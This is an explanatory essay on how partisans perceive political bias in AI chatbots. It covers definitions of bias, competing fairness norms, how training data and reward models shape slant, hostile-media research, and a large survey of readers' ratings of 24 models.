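# Partisan perception of bias in AI models, and what it does to trust and oversight

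## What it means to call an AI model biased

Academic researchers study political bias in AI models, AI companies test their products for it, and governments increasingly make policy about it. These models are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text. Most people use them through chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude. Much of the research is about whether the models' answers favor one political side, while a separate body of work is about the people who read the answers. Partisans, people committed to one side of a dispute, such as a party, cause or country, can disagree about whether an answer is biased and which side it favors. Their judgments affect which models they trust and what they ask of lawmakers.

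OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) includes a neutral test prompt about the role the US border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. Suppose a chatbot responds with a paragraph on smuggling, then one on asylum seekers and one on the labor market. A reader who wants stricter enforcement calls the answer left-wing because it gives sympathy for migrants as much weight as national security, while a reader who works with refugees calls the same answer right-wing because it opens with crime.

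### Bias as departure from a norm

Neither complaint makes sense without some idea of what the answer should have been. Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, builds a general theory on this point in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022). In an excerpt printed in Princeton Alumni Weekly, Kelly recounts that the word comes from lawn bowls, where makers weighted one side of the ball, usually with lead, so that it curved away from the straight line. Bias in Kelly's sense likewise involves "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness". A review of the book in Public Discourse (2023) illustrates the definition with a criminal court, which ought to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Every court sometimes fails at this because of poor evidence or honest error, but a court is biased when its failures follow a pattern, for instance because the judge presumes that defendants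 of one race are guilty.

A reviewer of *Bias* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews challenges the definition with the example of a basketball referee who misunderstands a rule and calls the same wrong foul against both teams equally often. The referee departs from the rules systematically, but most people would call this incompetence rather than bias. Kelly concedes that the theory differs from ordinary usage at the margins and presents it as a more precise version of the everyday notion. In *In Defense of Bias*, Kelly also responds to a rival account from Gabbrielle Johnson, arguing that many standard cases of bias are not best understood as involving underdetermination, where the evidence leaves the conclusion open. For political bias, the referee case suggests requiring that the departure favor one side. Under that requirement, a chatbot that confuses the dates of every party's election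 victories is unreliable, but a party has grounds to complain of bias if only its dates are wrong.

So people who accept different norms can reach different verdicts on the same answer without either misreading it. Kelly goes further, arguing that two equally informed people with opposing political views must each regard the other as biased, because each thinks the other has departed from what the evidence supports. The reviewer doubts that both can then keep their views unchanged, and suggests that perhaps both should become less confident if neither can show independently that the other is the biased one. On either view, a complaint is not wrong just because a partisan makes it.

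### Three norms for a political answer

Developers and researchers apply at least three different norms to political answers, often without separating them.

Balance requires an answer to fall midway between the sides. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) measures this on a five-point scale. A grader receives one left-wing and one right-wing text on the topic, called anchors, and places the model's answer between them, with 3 as "balanced". The midpoint depends on the anchors, so replacing a moderate right-wing text with an extreme one moves it to the right. A more basic difficulty, raised by Fisher, Appel and colleagues in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), is that the moderate views between left and right are also a political position.

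Accuracy requires an answer to fit the evidence. Fit with the evidence is a better standard than truth because people can be mistaken without being biased. Kelly's reviewer gives the example of people who once believed, on good evidence, that the sun circled the earth. An answer can be accurate in every sentence and still be biased under other norms. OpenAI says bias can include one-sided framing and selective evidence even when the individual facts are correct.

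Equal treatment, which developers usually call even-handedness, is judged by comparing a model's answers with each other. It requires the model to handle matching requests from opposing sides with the same helpfulness, depth and tone. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts, each making the same kind of request from opposite political positions. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other scores badly. *Poli-Bias* (2026) applies the idea to countries by swapping the states involved in legally equivalent actions and checking whether the analysis changes. All seven models in that study treated countries in tension or open conflict more unevenly than fictional or uncontested ones, partly because they refused requests about some countries and not others.

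These norms can conflict, most obviously where the evidence favors one side. For example, the scientific evidence shows that human activity is the main cause of recent global warming, but American voters are still divided by party on the question. A chatbot that says human activity is the main cause and explains why satisfies the norm of accuracy. On a scale with a left-wing and a right-wing anchor, the same answer will probably score left of center, because it agrees with the left-wing text on the main point. A chatbot that gives each camp a paragraph and leaves the question open could earn a perfect 3 while misleading its reader about the state of the science, a fault that Fisher and colleagues discuss as "both-sidesism".

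Treating users equally can conflict with being accurate. Suppose one user asks for a persuasive essay arguing that humans are warming the planet, and another asks for one arguing that they are not. A model that writes both equally well treats the users alike, but one of the essays will be full of bad science. If it instead writes the first and corrects the claim in the second request, it keeps to the evidence but treats the users differently. The conflict also arises where the evidence does not suit the left. Nuclear power has killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal, but an answer stating this may look slanted to a reader whose movement has campaigned against reactors.

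Developers tend to want their models to be balanced, accurate and even-handed. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, asks for all three in the same paragraph. It eases the conflict between these aims by asking for multiple perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking. The rule is sensible, but partisans can still argue over when it applies, because they also disagree about which questions experts have settled.

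The choice of norm also changes the results. In Anthropic's test, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness and Meta's Llama 4 only 66%. But the two models were nearly level, at 34% and 31%, on how often their answers acknowledged opposing views, which is closer to balance. Even a single norm leaves room for interpretation. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, acting as an automated grader, sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

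### What goes into a rating

In everyday speech, "bias" can mean two things that need separate names. Slant is a systematic tendency of a model's answers to favor one political side, regardless of who is reading. Perceived bias is a person's judgment that a model or its answer favors one side. Either can exist without the other. Calling a model slanted does not by itself criticize it, because whether slant is bias in Kelly's sense depends on which norm applies. A model that tends to agree with one party about the climate violates a norm of balance but may satisfy a norm of accuracy.

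Surveys and experiments record perceived bias, usually as a number. Imagine a scale from −3 (strongly favors the left) through 0 to +3 (strongly favors the right). Three things can move a reader's rating: the text, the reader's own commitments, and the source cue, meaning information about who produced the text, such as the developer's name or country. Adding a remainder for everything else gives a simple sum:

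**rating = slant + reader's leaning + source cue + noise**

The reader's leaning here means how much the reader's commitments shift the rating, in either direction. Noise covers inattention, idiosyncratic use of the scale, and chance variation in which answer the model gave. That variation matters because, as Fisher and colleagues note, a model that is neutral on average can still produce a biased answer on a particular occasion.

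Suppose, to illustrate the sum, that an answer has a slant of −1. A conservative reader who expects hostility shifts the rating by −1 and reports −2, while a liberal reader shifts it by +1 and reports 0. The two-point gap comes from the readers, and the average of their ratings, −1, equals the slant. If the conservative then learns that the answer came from a company with a progressive reputation, the rating might fall to −2.5, with the source cue accounting for the extra half point. In the border example, the slant could be zero and the readers' opposing commitments could produce the whole disagreement, a pattern that communication researchers call the hostile media effect. But the sum also allows for one of those readers being right.

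Experiments can separate a text's slant from the effects of readers' partisanship and the developer's name. Showing the same text to opposing partisans holds the slant fixed, so a reliable difference between the groups' ratings must come from the readers. Showing the same text under different developer names isolates the effect of the name. Estimating the slant itself is harder. Averaging readers' ratings works only if the partisan shifts in those ratings cancel out, and they will not if one side reacts more strongly or makes up most of the sample.

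The sum also simplifies by treating the source cue as the same for everybody, whereas a Chinese developer's name may push an American and a Chinese reader in opposite directions. It does not imply that the reader's leaning is a mistake. If a liberal rates answers by accuracy and a conservative rates them by balance, their ratings will differ consistently along partisan lines even though both have read carefully.

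### How a model acquires political tendencies

A language model can have a political slant that nobody intended. It first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, most of it from the web. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training text behind three families of open models and sorted the documents by political leaning. Only about 5% of the documents in the main training sets were politically engaged. Among those, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every set, with ratios from 1.66 to 6.29 across all stages of training. On eight policy issues, the stances in the text correlated with the models' stances at 0.88 (1 would be a perfect match). Eight issues is a small sample and a correlation does not establish a cause, but the match was already present in most of the models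 before any later tuning.

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence rather than only a correlation. The researchers took Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, and gave it additional training on media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. After training on as few as 6,400 of these documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original in nearly 80% of comparisons when the questions were in Chinese. Legal censorship can reach a model in this way because a government that controls its press also shapes the text in that country's language, which developers anywhere may collect. Across 37 countries, the researchers also found that models answered more favorably about a government in its country's main language where media freedom was low, though this result is a correlation. Censorship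 can also act on developers directly, as in China's 2023 rules for generative AI services, which require providers to keep output in line with "core socialist values".

After the first stage, developers adjust the model with human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second program, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In the process, the language model can pick up whatever preferences the raters happen to have. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested three such reward models on 13,855 matched pairs of left- and right-leaning statements, and all three scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

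Fulay and colleagues then trained new reward models only to tell true statements from false ones, using data with almost no political content, and found a left lean in 11 of 12 cases. This suggests that a developer who trains for accuracy may shift a model's politics without meaning to. The experiment does not support the conclusion that the truth leans left, or that the test data did. Quirks of wording did not explain most of the effect, the researchers left its origin open, and on taxation the models scored the right-leaning statements higher.

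Developers also steer models on purpose. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message. Anthropic reports that it can make a substantial difference to political answers. The company also uses what it calls character training, which rewards answers that fit a written list of traits. One trait is answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. *An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the same two tools, now aimed at treating political viewpoints with equal depth and rigor. Such instructions can reduce a slant, but a developer with other aims could use them to create one.

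### Three views and five disputes

Researchers and critics explain perceived bias in three main ways. Some attribute it mainly to the perceiver, whose commitments make a fair answer look hostile. Others think users are noticing a real slant, and cite surveys in which members of both American parties place most models on the left. A third group considers the developer's identity fair evidence of what a model is likely to say, especially where a government can dictate the content.

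The views differ on five questions that evidence can address. Do opposing partisans see opposite biases in the same AI text, or do they agree on the direction and differ over the amount? Do people judge the same answer differently depending on the developer's nationality? When people perceive bias in a model, do they trust it less, use it less and resist its arguments, or do they respond to it much as before? Can any procedure make judgments of bias reliable enough for people on both sides to accept? Does polarized perception distort public oversight of AI developers? This last question is a practical concern now that the Trump administration is campaigning against "woke AI", as Fortune (2025) reported.

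## The view that perceived bias comes from the perceiver

Most of the evidence that perceived bias comes from the perceiver is about news rather than chatbots. For forty years, psychologists have studied how partisans can sincerely see a fair news report as hostile. If the same thing happens with AI models, a developer who receives a complaint that an answer is slanted learns something about the person complaining, but perhaps nothing about the answer.

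The research began with a telephone survey, which the Stanford psychologists Vallone, Ross and Lepper describe in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985). Three days before the 1980 US presidential election, they asked 160 registered voters whether the media had been fair. Two-thirds said yes. Of the voters who saw favoritism, 89% thought it worked against their own candidate. In this group, 96% of Ronald Reagan's supporters thought the media favored Jimmy Carter, and 83% of Carter's supporters thought the media favored Reagan. The result is suggestive, but the two camps may have followed different newspapers and channels, and each could have been describing its own news accurately.

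### The Beirut experiment

To rule that out, Vallone and colleagues had to show opposing partisans the same coverage. In September 1982, after the Israeli army moved into West Beirut, Christian militiamen massacred civilians in two refugee camps there, and American television journalists asked how far Israel was responsible. Over the next six weeks, the researchers recruited 144 Stanford students: 68 who called themselves pro-Israeli, 27 pro-Arab, and 49 with mixed or neutral feelings. The partisans already disagreed about Israel's share of the responsibility. On average, the pro-Israeli students put it at 22% and the pro-Arab students at 57%.

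They all watched the same six network news segments, 36 minutes in total, mostly in small groups of mixed sympathies, and then filled in a questionnaire.

| Average response | Pro-Israeli | Neutral or mixed | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favor) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favorable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavorable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
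| Neutral viewers who would become more negative toward Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Each partisan group thought the programs favored the other side. Pro-Israeli students said the networks blamed Israel for things they would have excused in another country, and pro-Arab students said the networks excused Israel for things they would have blamed another country for. Each group also guessed that the editors personally held views opposite to its own.

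The researchers thought the students' prediction about neutral viewers was perhaps their most important finding. Partisans would like to believe that an open-minded outsider who sees the evidence will come over to their side. These students expected the broadcasts to turn neutral viewers against their side, which suggests that they really perceived the coverage as hostile. Activists sometimes complain of bias to win better coverage, but students answering a psychologist's questionnaire had little to gain from a television network.

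### Different standards and different perceptions

Vallone and colleagues proposed two mechanisms, and the first can operate even when partisans agree about what was in the broadcast. Over the years, partisans readily accept evidence that favors their side and look for faults in evidence against it, so they come to believe that most of the sound evidence is on their side. They therefore expect a fair report to reflect that imbalance. Suppose a pro-Israeli viewer thinks the evidence favors Israel by 80 to 20, and a pro-Arab viewer thinks it goes against Israel by the same margin. If both judge a broadcast by its accuracy and agree that it split 50–50, each will still find it 30 points off, in opposite directions.

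In the second mechanism, partisans disagree about the content itself. The pro-Arab students thought 42% of the references to Israel were favorable and 26% unfavorable, while the pro-Israeli students thought unfavorable references were more than three times as common as favorable ones. Both groups watched the same 36 minutes of coverage, so at least one group was wrong unless they meant different things by "favorable".

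Under the second mechanism, people who remember a hostile program will naturally call it biased. To test whether this explained the whole difference in bias ratings, the researchers adjusted the ratings statistically for the content each student reported. A large gap between the two sides remained. Even partisans who perceived the same mixture of favorable and unfavorable material tended to disagree about whether it was fair, so both mechanisms seem to have contributed.

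The 1985 experiment could not show how the differences in perceived content arose. A chapter on the hostile media effect in *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication* describes two possibilities that later researchers tested. With selective recall, partisans remember the unfavorable parts of a report better than the rest. With selective categorization, they remember the same parts but classify more of them as hostile. In the earlier example of a chatbot's answer about the US border, selective recall might lead a reader who wants stricter enforcement to forget the paragraph on smuggling. With selective categorization, the reader might remember the whole answer but count the neutral paragraph on the labor market as an argument for immigration.

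Schmitt, Gunther and Liebhart compared these explanations in 2004 using coverage of genetically modified food, and selective categorization fitted the results better. According to the handbook, early studies supported the different-standards explanation too, but stricter tests favored categorization. However, Litovsky (2021), in *(Mis)perception of bias in print media*, considers the exact process uncertain because few studies have examined it directly.

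Litovsky also tested whether closer reading helps. In an online experiment, 102 Americans read a New York Times report of a knife attack on Israelis, without being told which newspaper had published it. They rated eight specific features, such as word choice, omissions and the headline, with the article in front of them, and judged its overall fairness without it. Their ratings of the specific features showed less bias than their overall verdicts. Participants who gave the overall verdict first found more bias in the details, as if looking for support for what they had already said.

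If readers judge the same article differently depending on how a researcher asks, some of the perceived bias must come from the readers. But in this experiment, the readers who got the specific questions also had access to the text, so it is unclear which of the two reduced the ratings. Litovsky alone also judged whether the article was neutral to begin with.

### Why news looks hostile and other evidence does not

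The hostile media effect, in which partisans see mixed news coverage as hostile to their side, seems to contradict biased assimilation, an equally well-known finding from some of the same psychologists. In biased assimilation, partisans find support for their views in material that others find inconclusive. In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence on whether it deters murder. Each side accepted the study that agreed with it and criticized the one that didn't, and the two sides ended up further apart.

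Whether partisans see material as biased against them may depend on how many people they expect it to reach. *Hostile media or fair and balanced reporting?*, from the UW-Madison College of Agricultural and Life Sciences, describes an experiment in which Albert Gunther and Kathleen Schmitt tested this with an article on genetically modified food. Their participants included biotechnology researchers who supported the technology and members of a food cooperative that opposed it. Some were told that the text came from a national newspaper, and others that it was a college student's essay. Both sides saw the text as hostile to their view when they thought it was a newspaper article. The effect disappeared when they thought a student had written it, and on some measures partisans saw the text as favoring their own view.

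The proposed explanation is that partisans reading an essay want only to protect their own opinion, so they notice whatever supports it. When they read a national newspaper, they also worry about how it will influence everyone else. In a follow-up that Litovsky summarizes, Gunther and Liebhart varied the author and the audience separately. Either a student author or a small audience was enough to remove the effect.

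A chatbot has features of both an essay and a mass medium. Each answer usually goes to one reader, but millions of people can put similar questions to the same model. On this account, a partisan who thinks only of the conversation on the screen should see less hostility than one who thinks of the model as a mass medium. Researchers would have to test this prediction with machine-written text.

Another explanation emphasizes group loyalty. The handbook describes a 2009 study by Gunther, Miller and Liebhart that separated how strongly people identified with a group from how extreme their opinions were. People who identified more strongly with the group viewed the coverage less favorably, while those with more extreme opinions viewed it relatively favorably. Sports fans show a similar effect without ideology. When Arpan and Raney gave fans a balanced story about their town's team, the fans found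 it less hostile if it appeared to come from their hometown newspaper than from a rival town's or a neutral one. But the newspaper's name is a source cue, and fans have some reason to expect a rival town's paper to favor its own team.

### Naive realism and the bias blind spot

These mechanisms explain why a report looks hostile, but not why partisans are so confident that the report is at fault. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, attribute this confidence to naive realism, the conviction that one sees the world as it is. They extend the idea from physical objects to politics. People who believe they see political events as they really are expect other reasonable people with the same information to agree with them. If someone doesn't, they conclude that the cause must be something about that person, such as self-interest, peer pressure or propaganda.

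To a partisan, a journalist who gives both sides equal weight has also failed to see what is obvious. Kelly's argument that well-informed opponents must regard each other as biased leads to a similar conclusion. Ordinary voters also show the expected pattern. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) asked 951 American visitors to a research website how well the word "biased" described the average Democrat and the average Republican. Members of each party thought it described the other party much better than their own.

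People could correct their naive realism if they noticed their own biases, but mostly they do not. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross described eight biases, including hostile media perception, to 24 Stanford students, who rated how much they and the average American showed each one. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students gave themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75, and they rated themselves lower on every bias.

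Stanford students might simply think they are smarter than the average American. When the researchers asked another class to compare themselves with their classmates, the overall gap was smaller, with ratings of 5.05 for themselves and 5.85 for their classmates. The gap was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases, which did not include hostile media perception. The evidence for a blind spot about hostile media perception is therefore weaker than the evidence for a blind spot in general.

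Two follow-up experiments support the general claim. In one, students who had rated themselves better than average read how people's tendency to overrate themselves could have affected their ratings, but they still insisted that they had been accurate. In the other, participants took a test of social intelligence alongside a peer, learned whether they had passed, and then judged whether it was a good test. People tend to think better of a test when they do well on it. The participants recognized this tendency in the peer's judgment but denied it in their own.

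Pronin, Gilovich and Ross attribute the denial to how people check themselves for bias. Someone who suspects a bias looks inward for signs of it, but introspection can't detect the process that produces it. They find only what seem to be sound reasons and conclude that they weren't biased. If this is right, asking users to be honest about their politics before they rate a chatbot will not remove the effect of those politics, because the users already believe they are being honest.

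### How large the effect is, and who shows it

The effect does not always appear. Between the 1980 survey and the Beirut experiment, Vallone and colleagues ran several pilot studies in which supporters of Carter and Reagan rated specific newspaper and magazine articles. The participants showed no general tendency to see hostile bias. The election was over by then, and few participants felt strongly about either candidate. The researchers concluded that they needed an issue with fiercer and more lasting partisanship, so they chose the Middle East.

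In the Beirut sample too, students who cared more saw more bias, as did those who said they knew more. Among pro-Israeli students, self-rated knowledge correlated at 0.31 with seeing bias against Israel, and among pro-Arab students it correlated at 0.41 with seeing bias in Israel's favor. These correlations fit the different-standards mechanism, because someone who knows more about a conflict can think of more facts that a report left out. They also make it unlikely that teaching partisans more about the issue would reduce their complaints. However, self-rated knowledge and emotional involvement correlated at 0.74, and the study could not fully separate their effects.

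Researchers had run scores of experiments and surveys on the effect by 2015, when Perloff reviewed the field. In a 2011 meta-analysis of 34 studies, Hansen and Kim found an average correlation of 0.296 between the side people were on and the bias they perceived. The effect was stronger among more involved people but also appeared among the less involved. In *The Hostile Media Effect*, a 2020 master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Krismer criticized Hansen and Kim's statistics and choice of studies. Some of those studies had asked people about the media in general, so opposing partisans could have had different coverage in mind, as in the 1980 survey.

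Krismer kept only studies in which both sides judged the same material on a scale running from bias for one side to bias for the other. This left 46 results from 23 studies. The average effect, measured as Hedges' *g*, was 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.93), which means the two sides' average ratings were 0.67 standard deviations apart. If ratings follow a bell curve and we draw one partisan from each side at random, their ratings will differ in the hostile direction about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Hansen and Kim's correlation converts to a *g* of roughly 0.62, so the two estimates are close even though they come from quite different sets of studies.

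The Beirut experiment's *g* of 2.24 is an outlier, the largest in Krismer's collection, and corresponds to about 94% of such pairs. On average, *g* fell by about 0.06 with each later year of publication. Nearly 80% of the variation in the results came from differences between the studies. A few results were close to zero, and one was reliably in the opposite direction, with partisans seeing the coverage as friendly. Expecting disagreements about AI to be as wide as those over Beirut would mean generalizing from the most extreme case.

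Krismer's analysis does not confirm that involvement matters. Studies that kept only people with clear opinions had an average effect of 0.62, against 0.81 for the others, and the difference was not significant. The result probably reflects mainly the difficulty of measuring involvement, which Krismer had to infer from how each study selected its participants. A study of South Korean students, cited in the handbook, suggests that the kind of involvement matters. Students whose values were tied to the issue tended to see coverage as hostile, but having something to gain or lose from the outcome did not have this effect.

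Krismer also separates the original effect from a weaker version that Gunther, Christen, Liebhart and Chia introduced in 2001, in a study of coverage of research on primates. In the relative hostile media effect, both sides agree which way a report leans, but the side it leans against sees a stronger lean than the side it favors. For example, supporters of animal research might rate an article as slightly favorable to it, while opponents rate the same article as very favorable. Each group then places the article closer to the other side's position than the other side does.

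Results of the original kind averaged 0.83 and results of the relative kind averaged 0.35, though this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Some of the difference comes from how Krismer sorted the results. A result counted as relative when both groups' averages fell on the same side of the midpoint, and groups whose averages fall on opposite sides tend to be further apart anyway. The relative version is probably more useful for AI models, because researchers can test how partisans react without first finding a perfectly neutral answer.

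People on the left and right often suspect that only the other side reasons this way. Ditto and colleagues tested this suspicion by combining 51 American experiments that together had more than 18,000 participants. In each, participants judged matched information that either suited or challenged their politics. In one, both Democrats and Republicans liked the same welfare policy better when told it came from their own party in Congress than when told it came from the other. Across all the experiments, the average bias was a correlation of 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a difference too small to be meaningful.

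These experiments measured whether people approve of congenial information, not which side they think a news report favors, so they support the perceiver view only indirectly. Ditto and colleagues also acknowledge that reasonable prior expectations are hard to rule out as an explanation. And partisans who show equal bias in the laboratory may not complain equally outside it. The handbook cites survey evidence that Republicans are more likely than Democrats to see the media as hostile, and links this to conservative leaders' repeated claims of liberal bias and to conversations among people who agree with them. We cannot determine from a survey about the media in general how much of that difference comes from such claims and how much from the coverage.

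### Whether the Beirut coverage was fair

The main objection to the 1985 experiment is that its neutral students also thought the coverage was biased against Israel. They rated the broadcasts 3.8, when fair broadcasts should have been rated near 5. If the neutral students were right, the pro-Israeli students exaggerated a real slant and the pro-Arab students missed it.

The other answers make the objection stronger. The pro-Israeli students' counts of favorable and unfavorable references, and their predictions about neutral viewers, were almost the same as the neutral students'. Only the pro-Arab group stood out. If the neutral students are the standard, the experiment shows that one side misperceived the programs' content, not that both did.

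Vallone and colleagues replied that American opinion generally favored Israel at the time, so students who called themselves neutral may have leaned toward Israel without realizing it. They also noted that only the neutral students who knew relatively little about the conflict shared the pro-Israeli students' view of the coverage, while those who knew about as much as a typical partisan gave ratings midway between the two partisan groups. These are good reasons not to treat 3.8 as the true slant, but they do not show that the coverage had no slant. The researchers said they had no objective measure of fairness and left it to others to analyze the broadcasts.

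The experiment proves that the viewers' commitments changed their ratings. Everyone saw the same programs from the same networks, so neither slant nor source can explain the 3.8-point gap between the pro-Israeli average of 2.9 and the pro-Arab average of 6.7. (The neutral group's rating also happened to be 3.8.) But the gap does not show how much each side misjudged the coverage. If the coverage was exactly fair, the pro-Israeli students were off by 2.1 points and the pro-Arab students by 1.7. If the neutral group was right, the errors were 0.9 and 2.9. If the coverage deserved a 2.9, the pro-Israeli students made no error. And if the two sides applied different norms of fairness, some of the gap may not be error.

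Litovsky cites a 2000 meta-analysis of 59 studies that found negligible bias in news coverage of American presidential campaigns since 1948. When the measured bias is that small, the perceiver view is the natural explanation for why partisans on both sides see the media as hostile. That explanation is less secure for any source whose bias nobody has measured.

By the same reasoning, complaints from both sides don't show that an answer is neutral. Journalists sometimes defend their work by citing such complaints. Ron Seely, a Wisconsin newspaper reporter whose article on mercury emissions drew complaints from both environmentalists and power companies, said he felt he had done his job if both sides complained. AI companies may be tempted to think so too. Suppose an answer has a slant of −1, slightly to the left on the earlier seven-point scale, and each side's commitments shift its rating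 by two points. Conservatives will rate the answer −3 and liberals +1. Both will complain that it favors the other side, although it leans left.

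## The view that users are noticing a real slant

The perceiver view is most convincing when each side thinks an answer favors the other, but American readers of AI-written answers mostly agree on which way the answers lean. In the largest independent study of the question, both Democrats and Republicans judged that nearly all the models lean toward the Democrats. Partisanship might explain why Republicans report this, but it is a poor explanation for why Democrats do too.

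### How readers scored 24 models

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall ran the study in 2025. Hall doubted that the political quizzes in earlier research resembled anything people do with a chatbot, so the team chose questions that a typical user might ask. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that they asked 24 models from eight companies 30 questions on topics such as school vouchers, transgender rights and the death penalty. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 10,007 Americans then made 180,126 assessments of the answers, or 18 each. The participants compared answers head to head, without knowing which model had written them.

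Hall describes the scoring in *AI's Political Architecture*. Readers judge whether an answer is slanted and in which direction, and the researchers average the judgments for each model. Suppose "slanted left" counts as −1, "not slanted" as 0 and "slanted right" as +1. If 45 of 100 readers say left, 40 say neither and 15 say right, the score is −0.30. The researchers call this slant, but it is an average of perceived bias. Comparing two models' answers to the same question helps separate differences between the models from the readers' own biases, because a reader who finds everything left-wing will tend to lower both scores and leave the gap between them unchanged.

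A survey could instead ask only which of two answers leans further left. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model:

**P(A is further left than B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)**

Here *a* and *b* are the leftward scores of the two answers. If readers choose A three times out of four, *a* is about 1.1 higher than *b*. But adding 10 to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so these choices can rank the models but can't show which score is neutral. To support a claim that nearly all models lean left, readers must also judge which way the answers lean, and the result depends on what those readers consider neutral.

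On 18 of the 30 questions, readers in both parties thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left. Readers thought one widely used model leaned left on 24. They saw the strongest lean in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, which they rated the least slanted. The models from Elon Musk's company xAI had the second-strongest perceived lean, although Musk advertises them as unbiased. Republicans perceived a stronger lean than Democrats did and saw one in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw a lean in those of seven. Harrison also reports that Google's and the Chinese company DeepSeek's models were on average statistically indistinguishable from neutral. That is hard to reconcile with the count of seven, so the ranking of the companies is safer to rely on than that count.

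A later round, covering major models available by late summer 2025, had similar results. Readers rated every model except Google's Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, and this time they rated xAI's Grok furthest left. Republicans again saw the most slant. Democrats saw a left lean in three of the five models for which Hall gives results by party.

### What agreement between the parties implies

This is the relative hostile media effect, in which both sides agree on the direction of the slant but differ over the amount. Readers' commitments can therefore explain only part of the result. Suppose Republicans rate a model −0.4 on average and Democrats rate it −0.1. If each party's commitments only make answers look more hostile to its own side, Republicans have overstated the left lean and Democrats have understated it, so the true slant lies between the two ratings.

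In the Beirut experiment, the two groups' ratings fell on opposite sides of the neutral point, so they could not show the direction of any slant. When both groups' ratings fall on the left, the readers' partisanship alone cannot explain why they perceive a slant in that direction.

Democrats might still call an answer left-wing for another reason, such as AI's reputation. If everyone has heard that AI is "woke", readers from both parties may see what they expect. Hiding the models' names answers part of this objection. Readers who think of OpenAI as a progressive San Francisco company could not apply that belief to its answers, and the score for xAI's models is roughly the opposite of what Musk's reputation would predict.

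But the design does not rule out that AI's general reputation affected the ratings, because respondents still knew they were judging AI models. A belief about AI in general should push every model's score in the same direction by a similar amount. It would not explain why OpenAI's perceived lean was four times Google's, or why readers rated an answer about the death penalty from Amazon's model, Nova, as fairly right-slanted. And if the belief made every model seem much further left, Gemini, which scored close to neutral, would actually have to lean right by about as much. A small effect remains possible, and could matter for the models that Democrats placed only just left of center.

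### What happened when models were told to be neutral

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed models to take a neutral stance and showed readers the results. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba had originally answered a question about the death penalty by saying that abolition "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". The answer left out victims' families and the possibility of deterrence, and readers thought it leaned left. A Google model instructed to be neutral gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

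Readers found the answers less biased and better in quality when the models were instructed to be neutral. Perceived bias fell particularly among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models again. This is some of the best evidence for the view that users notice a real slant. The instruction changed the answers but not the readers' politics, so the fall in perceived bias must have come from the text.

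It is less clear what in the text readers were responding to. The neutral answers contained more words such as "complex", "careful" and "balance". A model could add those words to a one-sided argument, and readers might rate it as fairer even though it explained the other side no better. The Google answer did more than add such words, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the vocabulary from the effect of the arguments.

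Telling models to be neutral also risks "both-sidesism". Hall recalls that in February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's meme tweets or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini said it was up to each person to decide. Google quickly fixed the problem.

Hall also found that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers scored as unslanted. Hall takes this to mean that Americans do not want a chatbot that echoes their politics. That may be right, but if the same readers supplied both ratings, naive realism, the tendency to take one's own opinions for plain fact, would produce the same pattern. Readers would call an answer they agree with unslanted and also rate it highly.

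### Whether readers mistook facts for partisanship

An accurate answer can look partisan, as it can on climate change. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall do not think this explains their results, because their topics mostly involve trade-offs between values, which facts cannot settle, and because members of both parties and independents all saw slant on many of those topics.

The first reason works well for the Alibaba answer, which was based on fairness and the worth of a human life, but less well for questions that mix values and evidence. For example, debates over the death penalty and school vouchers also involve the empirical questions of whether executions deter murder and whether vouchers improve test scores.

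The second reason, that Democrats and Republicans agree on the direction of the slant, is weaker than it looks. A Democrat who accepts that human activity is warming the planet, and knows that Democrats say so more often than Republicans, may well label the statement left-leaning while believing it. A Republican would label it the same way, and the two would agree on the direction of a "slant" in an answer that only reported the science. Such agreement is evidence that the parties don't perceive slant in opposite directions, but it may come from a shared habit of sorting facts by who usually cites them.

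A direct test would use questions with clear factual answers. Hall told Harrison that the team planned one, and that readers might see bias in a model that stuck to the facts. Without such a test, the study is better evidence of a left lean on value questions than of one in political answers in general.

### Measurements that do not ask users

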